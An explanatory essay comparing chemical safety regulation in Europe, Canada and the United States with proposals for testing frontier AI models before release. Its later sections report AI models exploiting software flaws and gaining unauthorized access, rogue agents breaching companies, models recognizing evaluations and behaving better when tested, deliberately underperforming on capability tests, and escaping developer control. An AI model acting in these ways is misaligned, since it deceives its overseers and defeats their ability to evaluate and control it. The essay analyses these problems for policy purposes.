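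Most of the files the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked were deficient. In 2015, it found gaps in 88 of 107 priority files, most often in data on mutations and harm before birth. Food Packaging Forum (2016) reports that the gaps were mostly due to poorly justified waivers. Such a waiver can do more damage than a blank entry because a reader may mistake it for an answer. In 2016, 183 checks led to 168 requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018, companies had failed to provide important safety information in 211 of 286 cases (74%).

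These figures make the files look somewhat worse than they are, partly because ECHA does not choose files at random. In 2024, for instance, it focused on files that might have gaps, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. A file also fails if any one of its many entries is inadequate.

Umweltbundesamt (2020), a study by the German environment agency, assessed individual entries instead of whole files. It examined eight kinds of toxicity and environmental data, along with estimates of environmental exposure, in files for substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. On average, it judged 45% of the data compliant and 24% non-compliant, and could not decide about the other 31%. If each of eight entries had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the rest, 89% of files would contain at least one failure. A careless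 company probably fails several entries at once, which would lower that share. Still, 80 or 90% of files can fail even when much of the data in them is sound.

Checking improves the files. Slides published by BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, show that companies ended up with compliant information in 1,235 of 1,442 concluded evaluations, or 86%. Results were worse in 2025, when about 70% of companies had supplied what ECHA asked for and the agency referred the other 30% of cases to national authorities for enforcement. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that poor data and late updates remain a problem.

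A company can usually keep selling a substance while studies are missing, so in practice the rule is closer to requiring a registration file than requiring complete data. ECHA could get data faster if companies that did not supply the missing studies lost their registrations, as with older American pesticides.

### The authorisation list and restrictions

REACH has two main ways of dealing with a substance once the data suggest it is dangerous. One, used for the worst substances, is to require companies to get permission for each use. ECHA first puts a "substance of very high concern" on a candidate list, usually because it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or because it persists and builds up in living things. The list had 253 entries in February 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then moves some of these to the authorisation list, which had 59 entries by 2022.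 After a set date, nobody may use a substance on the authorisation list without an authorisation. An applicant has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

By March 2019 the Commission had granted 185 authorisations and refused none, which suggests lenient review. That same month, an EU court annulled an authorisation for two lead pigments because the Commission had not properly established that there were no alternatives. But the number of refusals is a poor measure of the list's effect, because companies that can easily replace a listed substance have no reason to apply for authorisation.

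The other way is restriction, which bans or limits particular uses. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. More than 21,000 substances are registered, but a single restriction can cover a large group. In January 2023, five countries proposed one covering more than 10,000 PFAS.

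REACH made companies supply the data, but regulators who want to restrict a substance still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. As a result, Europe had far more information than the United States but was also slow to use it. By late 2018, national officials had finished evaluating 94 of the 352 substances they had chosen for detailed study. They judged existing uses of 46 to be unsafe, and governments had begun to act on 12 of those. Of 196 substances still under evaluation, 126 lacked the data needed to show that they were safe.

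### The cost, and who avoids it

Before REACH took full effect, a common estimate of the cost of compliance was about €5 billion over 11 years, though other estimates varied widely. That is about €230,000 for each of 21,500 substances. Averaged over the 11 years, it is less than 0.1% of the chemical industry's annual sales of roughly €500 billion. Supporters expected the law to save billions in health care, but much of that saving is hard to check because it would come from preventing cancers that take decades to appear.

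Some companies face serious costs that an average doesn't show. Suppose a small firm sells two tonnes of a specialist dye a year at €20 a kilogram. A €30,000 registration file would take most of its €40,000 revenue for the year. Lighter requirements at low tonnage are a reasonable response, although they leave the least-known chemicals with the least data. Companies registering the same substance can also split the cost, but some leave the joint file and submit their own. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 of these separate files and found almost all non-compliant.

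The industry has a better case against paying twice for the same data. When Britain left the EU, its government planned to make companies register their chemicals again in a separate British system. The British trade association called this a "hugely expensive duplication". Regulators would have learned little that the EU's chemicals agency in Helsinki didn't already know, and officials later looked for a way to avoid copying the European data. Health groups opposed industry proposals to streamline the system because they feared this would weaken it. Their fear was fair, but the sensible answer was to get access to the European studies.

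European companies also complain that competitors abroad ignore the rules. Inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks on imports, and one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Textination's *ECHA* adds that the inspectors had targeted products they expected to fail, so this is not the rate for all imports. It is still high enough to matter, because a firm that skips registration can undercut one that paid for the tests.

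Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, published a ten-point plan in February 2025 to simplify REACH. According to pinfa (2026), Cefic wants regulators to act on risk, not on hazard alone. Regulators would then depend more on exposure data, much of which companies supply.

### The revision that did not happen

The European Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. It planned to improve the registration files, identify dangerous substances more reliably, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten control of imports. It postponed the proposal several times. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's drafts, rejected one on September 26, 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans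 for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

Roswall's reason was that companies needed legal certainty. The Council's paper also cites high energy prices and foreign competition. Campaigners blame lobbying, and Food Packaging Forum (2026) repeats a count of 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, compared with 14 with civil society. The count shows that industry had more access, but not why the Commission changed its position.

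The Commission can still change the technical annexes without a new law. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, wrote in September that registration of polymers appeared to be no longer under consideration and that nobody yet knew which smaller changes would go ahead.

One candidate is a mixture assessment factor, which would lower each chemical's exposure limit to account for people's exposure to other chemicals. If the safe dose of a solvent is 10 milligrams a day and the factor is 5, its maker has to keep exposure below 2 milligrams a day. A newer version would divide the permitted risk among substances according to how much each contributes, an idea adapted from the way EPA adds up exposures to pesticides. This seems fairer than applying one factor to every substance, but it needs better exposure data, and the existing files are often poor.

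### Canada sorts everything once

Canada began by sorting its existing chemicals rather than demanding tests. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act of 1999 gave the ministers of health and the environment seven years to go through the Domestic Substances List, which consisted mainly of substances in commercial use in Canada in the mid-1980s. They finished on time, in September 2006.

A substance could qualify for closer study in two ways:

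- Canadians had a particularly high potential for exposure to it.
- It was toxic to people or other organisms, and it was also persistent or bioaccumulative. "Persistent" meant, for example, a half-life of at least two days in air or six months in water. "Bioaccumulative" meant, for example, that its concentration in an organism could reach 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.

Most of the substances had few measurements, so the scientists relied heavily on structure–activity prediction. About 4,300 substances, or 19% of the list, met the criteria, and the remaining 18,700 or so were set aside.

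Canada launched its Chemicals Management Plan in December 2006 to deal with 4,300 chemicals by 2020, about 500 of them high priorities. The government reviewed around 200 of these high-priority chemicals in batches, asked companies for information on each, and warned that it would make a decision even if information was missing. This gave companies a reason to submit any data suggesting that a chemical was safe. One early batch included bisphenol A, which Canada banned from baby bottles in 2010.

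By the early 2020s the Canadian government had dealt with the great majority of the 4,300 substances and found roughly 500 of them harmful. That is about 300 substances a year, compared with EPA's two. The rates are not directly comparable, because Canadian officials assessed many substances in groups and cleared hundreds at a time after a quick screening, while an EPA risk evaluation is far more detailed. Canada's definition of "harmful" also depends on exposure there, so a dangerous chemical that nobody in the country used might not count. The Canadian record still suggests that an agency can get through thousands of substances if the law lets it make short assessments of the less worrying ones.

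Some of these judgments were hard, as with siloxane D5, an ingredient of deodorants and hair products. Canadian assessors concluded that it was harmful to the environment. The silicone industry objected, and in 2011 an independent board of review decided that D5 posed no danger. In 2018 the EU put D5 on its candidate list as very persistent and very bioaccumulative. Both decisions may be defensible, because the board judged the risk in the Canadian environment, while the EU judged the properties of the substance.

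D5 was reviewed again because its makers had money at stake, but nobody has a similar reason to appeal when officials wrongly set a substance aside. If 3% of the 18,700 substances set aside were harmful, that would be about 560, more than the plan found among the 4,300. A random sample of 100 from the 18,700 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful substance, so a modest study could show whether the sorting had gone badly wrong.

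Sorting all the substances only once also ties their order to what scientists knew and what people used at the time. Canada recognized the problem and began to review new evidence to identify further priorities. In 2023 its Parliament amended the Act to require a new plan of priorities and to let members of the public ask for a substance to be assessed.

Canada would be in a stronger position if it had collected basic data before sorting its chemicals, and Europe if it had checked more of its data before accepting them. Each can now make some use of the other's work. The 38 members of the OECD have agreed to accept one another's safety tests if laboratories follow the organisation's guidelines and good laboratory practice, according to Stucki and colleagues. Canadian officials could therefore compare their 2006 predictions with studies in the European files, starting with substances they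 set aside but later tests found to be toxic. They might have to pay companies for the full reports, but they would not have to repeat the animal tests.

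## What chemical review suggests for testing AI models before release

In Europe, a company must register a chemical before selling a tonne or more of it a year. In the United States, no federal law requires a company to submit safety data before it releases an AI model, even one that millions of people will use. Most concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that AI models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

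### Who tests models in December 2026

The main federal review comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order creates classified tests that measure how well a model can hack into computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to give it up to 30 days of access to those models before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

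Developers can refuse the 30-day review, and the government has no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

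On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed on dates, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is supposed to hire an outside auditor and set up its own team to oversee the safety of its models by the end of December. By January 31, 2027, each is also supposed to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

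California, New York and Illinois have gone further by requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, as Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

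The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, but the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and restrict or recall it. Under the Act, enforcement could begin on August 2, 2026.

| Rule | Who tests | Can officials stop a release? |
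|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The company, with yearly outside audits in Illinois | No approval needed before release |
| EU AI Act | The company, and the Commission if it chooses | Not routinely, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

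Congress may change this with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. But no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What AI writers have taken from other industries

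In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) look to chemical law for help with the narrow problem of governing models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. They reviewed seven industries and focused on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, because accidents with these can spread fast and are hard to undo.

American regulators oversee some uses of a product before it goes on sale. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the EPA the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people who will receive it or be exposed. A pesticide maker needs an experimental use permit. A laboratory must register with the health department and submit plans for security, safe handling and emergencies just to possess Ebola virus.

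Based on these rules, Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before using it internally. They also recommend that companies limit which staff can use the model and for what, share test results with selected government agencies, and agree on emergency plans with those agencies.

Their account makes chemical law look stricter than it is. They write that a pesticide maker needs a permit to begin pre-sale testing, but trials on up to ten acres generally don't need one. By their own description, the research exemption for industrial chemicals requires a company to review only the health information it already has or receives from others. It doesn't have to run any tests, so a company that knows nothing about its new solvent can easily meet the requirement. The pathogen rules are a better precedent for a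 dangerous model because they apply from the moment of possession.

*Certified Safe* (2024), an earlier proposal, takes aircraft as its model. In the United States, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The proposal would apply a similar process to any AI model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computing power:

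- Before training, the developer gets permission by describing the model, its expected abilities and its security.
- During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
- If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the company may release it and the safety measures it must keep up afterwards.

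*Certified Safe* supports its choice by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, in which it counts two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Certification has probably made flying much safer, but the 737 MAX shows that the reliability of an approval depends on how well the regulator can check the manufacturer's evidence.

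Neither proposal is mainly about what went wrong with chemical review. The comparisons below with tonnage, expired deadlines and untested older products are inferences from the chemical record, except where an AI source is cited.

### Computing power as the new tonnage

Europe decided how much data each chemical needed mainly by tonnage. AI laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

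6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. A model between those thresholds would face the EU's stricter duties but fall outside California's law.

Compute has the same practical advantage as tonnage, since the company knows the figure and regulators don't need safety data to use it. The developer can also estimate it before training the model. Compute may be a better signal than tonnage, which is a rough guide to exposure but not to toxicity. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm.

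The weakness of a compute threshold is that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. *Certified Safe* reports that algorithms have been improving about as fast as compute has been growing, which was more than fourfold a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both thresholds. A toxic solvent, by contrast, doesn't become easier to make in harmful amounts every year. *Certified Safe* lists the possible failure of a compute threshold among its five main obstacles and recommends research on better ways to filter models.

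The executive order instead classifies models by ability. Agencies run the hacking tests and designate any model that scores above a threshold as a "covered frontier model" (the order's term, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). Testing ability measures something much closer to the danger. But a model that is poor at hacking might still help somebody make a biological weapon, just as a solvent can pass the Ames test and still damage the brain.

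Regulators could use a low compute threshold to decide which models get a set of quick tests covering several kinds of harm, then use the results to decide which get a full review. Chemical regulators use the same staged approach, but AI regulators have a large advantage because they have far fewer products to test.

TSCA started with 62,000 existing chemicals. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says the bill covers only a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Certified Safe* also expects the number of models to stay small because they are expensive, and projects that training one could cost $1 billion by 2027. If a thorough review cost $10 million, it would add 1% to that. Regulators could afford to test every frontier model instead of guessing which few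 to examine.

Whoever tests AI models before release would still have to decide which harms to test for first. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government completed its framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, so starting with hacking is sensible. But hacking may get most of the attention because people already know how to measure it, much as toxicologists kept studying lead and copper. Reserving part of the testing budget for harms nobody has seen yet would be a cheap precaution.

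### Who produces the evidence

Companies tested pesticides far more thoroughly than industrial chemicals, largely because the law required it. California's AI law falls between the two systems. *Trust but Verify* describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while lawmakers are still unsure what to require. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

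The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory disclosure as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals, since the Ames test has remained useful for fifty years, while an AI test can become too easy within months. A statute that listed exact tests might soon require companies to spend money on useless ones.

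But disclosure alone leaves a company free to avoid the most awkward tests. An AI company that never checks whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus has no bad result to disclose, like a manufacturer that filed a TSCA notice without toxicity data. California's approach is better than the old TSCA notice because outsiders can see what a published safety framework leaves out. A stronger rule would name the harms every developer must test for and let an agency update the tests without waiting for Congress.

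Somebody also has to check the results. European officials found serious gaps in most of the chemical files they examined, even though companies had filled in every required entry. Yearly audits like those Illinois requires could reveal such gaps in AI companies' evidence, but only if the auditors are competent and independent.

The leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how testing AI models before release could go wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock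 of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Bullock's worry is reasonable. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories sold invalid studies to chemical companies for years, and a ban on payment by results would not have stopped it, because a laboratory can please customers without any such agreement. The companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. The government could instead collect a fee from the developer and assign the evaluator. For the federal hacking tests, the Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that don't depend on developers for money. These centres would also provide the outside check that is missing while the NSA's director both writes and applies the standard.

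### When the review period runs out

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA did nothing for 90 days. American drug law once had a similar rule. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people, after its maker tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress responded with a law that let a company sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration rejected it within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the review period to 180 days and required the agency's approval before sale.

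The 2026 AI order is weaker than any of these rules. When the 30 days end, a developer can release the model even if the reviewers have found a serious danger or have not finished. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A shorter review is less of a problem for AI than it would be for chemicals. A cancer study in rats takes two years because the rats have to grow old, but evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model at once and repeat an experiment overnight. Thirty days may be enough for many automated tests, but it is less likely to be enough for experiments with human volunteers, or for fixing a problem and checking the fix.

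Requiring a decision on every model would remove the incentive to stall until the deadline passes, but it could also create a queue like EPA's for new chemicals. A model delayed by more than a year might be obsolete before anybody could buy it.

If reviewers miss their deadline, a compromise between automatic release and indefinite delay would be to let the developer offer the model to a limited number of customers, with close monitoring, until the review is finished. The company would keep part of its market despite the agency's staff shortage, and fewer people would be exposed to a model that had not been fully reviewed. EPA did something similar when it let companies sell two semiconductor chemicals under restrictions while they completed the missing tests.

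### Released models, updates and open copies

TSCA let every existing chemical stay on sale without review, and vinyl chloride had still not been evaluated almost fifty years later. The EU's 2024 AI Act exempts older general-purpose models only temporarily, giving developers of those released before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. This should be manageable, because there are dozens of powerful older models rather than tens of thousands of chemicals. Many of these models will also disappear without regulation, because customers switch to better models much faster than factories replace a solvent.

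One-time approval is harder to justify for AI models than for chemicals. Methylene chloride is the same molecule it was in 1976, but developers retrain AI models, change their instructions and connect them to new tools after release. Users can also make a model more capable by running it with better software. A model that could only write text when evaluators tested it might be able to send email and move money a month later.

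Chemical law offers a partial answer through the significant new use rule, which requires a company to notify EPA before it uses a chemical in certain new ways. *Certified Safe* proposes attaching conditions to each approval for the same reason. An AI version could require new tests when a developer substantially retrains a model, weakens its safeguards or gives it access to important systems. The rule would need to exempt small updates, because developers might delay security fixes if each one required a new review.

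The other large difference is that a company can undo some model releases. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model within minutes, which a chemical manufacturer cannot do with a solvent it has already sold. Trial and error is therefore safer with hosted models, provided the company is watching for trouble and the harm builds up slowly enough to stop.

An open model is one whose parameters anybody can download. Once people have copied it, the developer can't recall it, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. As with PCBs, stopping production leaves the existing supply in circulation, though PCBs eventually break down. Open release lets outside researchers study a model and small firms use it cheaply, but the case for testing before release is strongest here because a mistake is permanent. A stolen model raises the same problem, which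 is one reason *Certified Safe* calls for security checks before training begins.

National rules can do little about an open model from another country. An American regulator could restrict its use by American companies but could not remove existing copies. The same limit applies to pollution that crosses borders, and countries dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals by signing a treaty.

### Use inside the company

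A frontier model can do harm before its developer sells access to it, because employees may already be using it to write the company's code, run experiments or help build the next model. These are some of the most dangerous uses for a model with a hidden tendency to deceive people or evade their control. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may keep their strongest models to themselves for longer as the models become more useful for research.

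A rule that applies only on release would miss a model that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues think the EU's AI Act may already apply, because it covers putting an AI system into service for a company's "own use in the Union". This reading is plausible but uncertain. The definition they rely on covers AI systems, but the Act's heaviest duties for frontier developers apply to models. The definition might also not cover a model that a company uses only at its offices in San Francisco. California's law addresses the gap more directly by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

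Stix and colleagues mention, but don't develop, a useful dividing line in chemical law. The research exemption ends when a company uses any amount of the chemical for another commercial purpose, and the company then normally has to file a notice. Under a similar rule, an AI company could let a few safety researchers study a new model on an isolated network without seeking approval. It would have to finish specified tests, and perhaps notify the government, before using thousands of copies to write its software.

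Requiring a permit for the first experiment would be a mistake, since nobody can test a model without running it. But a developer that expects a model to have extremely dangerous abilities should have its security and emergency plans ready before training finishes, an approach based on the pathogen rules.

### Models that recognize a test

A rat in a cancer study cannot change the result by recognizing that it is being tested, but an AI model sometimes can. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that frontier models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behaved better when they appeared to recognize one.

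Suppose a model acts deceptively in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Evaluators will see deception in only 1% of their tests on average. If they run 100 tests, there is a 37% chance that they will see none at all. If the model couldn't recognize tests, that chance would be less than 1%.

Running more tests would reveal the deception eventually, but evaluators would still underestimate how common it was by a factor of five. It would help to make the tests realistic, examine the model's internal workings, and monitor what it does after release. Chemical regulators face a similar problem when laboratory animals respond differently from people, so they divide the dose found safe in animals by ten or more. AI evaluators have no equally well-established safety factor, because nobody knows how far the next model's behaviour will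 differ from its test results.

This problem affects some tests much more than others. Breaking into a secure computer during a test proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may be either incapable or deliberately holding back. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. The same is true of chemical screening tests that can identify a substance as a possible hazard but can't show that it is safe.

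Deliberate misuse is another difference between chemicals and AI models. Most people try to avoid swallowing a toxic chemical, but thousands may look for a way around a model's safeguards, and the first to succeed can tell the others. A test with a few hundred ordinary requests would therefore be little evidence that the model is safe in the hands of a determined criminal, so evaluators have to spend part of their time attacking it as a criminal would.

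### Acting on a bad result

EPA's long struggle with asbestos and methylene chloride shows that evidence of danger achieves little if the agency can't act on it. American reviewers of AI models are in an even weaker position. If the NSA found that a new model could shut down a power grid, the executive order would give it no authority to stop the release. The developer would probably cooperate, since a disaster would badly hurt its business, but a company racing a competitor might convince itself that the reviewers were too cautious.

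Anthropic's draft bill would give the government only a very narrow power to block models. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public.

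Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

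The draft resembles the position the House took on new chemicals in 1976, when it insisted that EPA get a court injunction before keeping a product off the market. A good argument for involving a judge is that an administration could punish a company it disliked by blocking its models. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft with that fear in mind. Secret tests and unpublished criteria make such abuse easier.

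The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a three-month delay would cost $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a delay is worthwhile if it would remove at least a quarter of the risk. A court might still decide that a 2% chance is not imminent, and people might already have downloaded the model by the time the danger was clear enough to prove.

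Congress could set two standards of proof. In the 1988 chemical cases, the courts let EPA order tests on weaker evidence than it needed to restrict a product. An AI regulator could similarly impose a short hold, perhaps 30 days, if it had a reasonable basis for serious concern. It would need stronger evidence and a judge's approval to extend the hold or ban the model. This would protect the company from political interference without requiring the government to prove in advance that the model would cause a catastrophe.

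### The case against prior approval

Delay has been the most influential objection in Washington. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Taft recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns about American competitiveness, and then cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

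Delaying a model's release can harm safety as well as profits, just as delay can when a safer solvent waits for EPA review. A new model may be better at finding software flaws for engineers to fix, or may behave better than the model it replaces. Giving trusted partners early access reduces the harm from delay for them, but not for a hospital or a small software company outside the group. The partners also gain a commercial advantage, so the government should publish its criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the federal standards institute, NIST, to set those criteria.

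Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. A developer spending $1 billion on training can easily afford a $10 million review, but the same review would ruin a firm with only $20 million. Big developers can also afford lobbyists and may help write the tests. This objection is weaker when the law exempts small developers and less capable models, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend, but it is still a good reason to keep evaluators independent and avoid secret criteria where possible. EPA moved chemicals for data centres to the front of its queue, which shows how easily a government can favour an industry when it controls the order of review.

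The most serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough. An aircraft engineer knows roughly how much force will break a wing, but nobody has an equally reliable way to show that a frontier model will not deceive its users or help a terrorist. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this. Two of the five main obstacles it identifies are writing a complete list of requirements for safe release and designing experiments that show whether a model meets them. It asks governments and companies to improve evaluation methods now so that approval can work later.

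Poor tests could make things worse if an approval protected the developer from lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on Roundup, an EPA-approved label can block a claim that the manufacturer should have warned of cancer. Congress should be wary of giving AI developers similar protection, or of overriding state safety laws, in return for passing tests that may miss the main danger.

The weakness of the tests is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason not to test, because a bad failure is still important information. Regulators could start by making a few tests mandatory and holding back models with alarming results, without certifying the others as safe. They would then learn which tests predict trouble after release, and they need to know that before they can run a full approval system.
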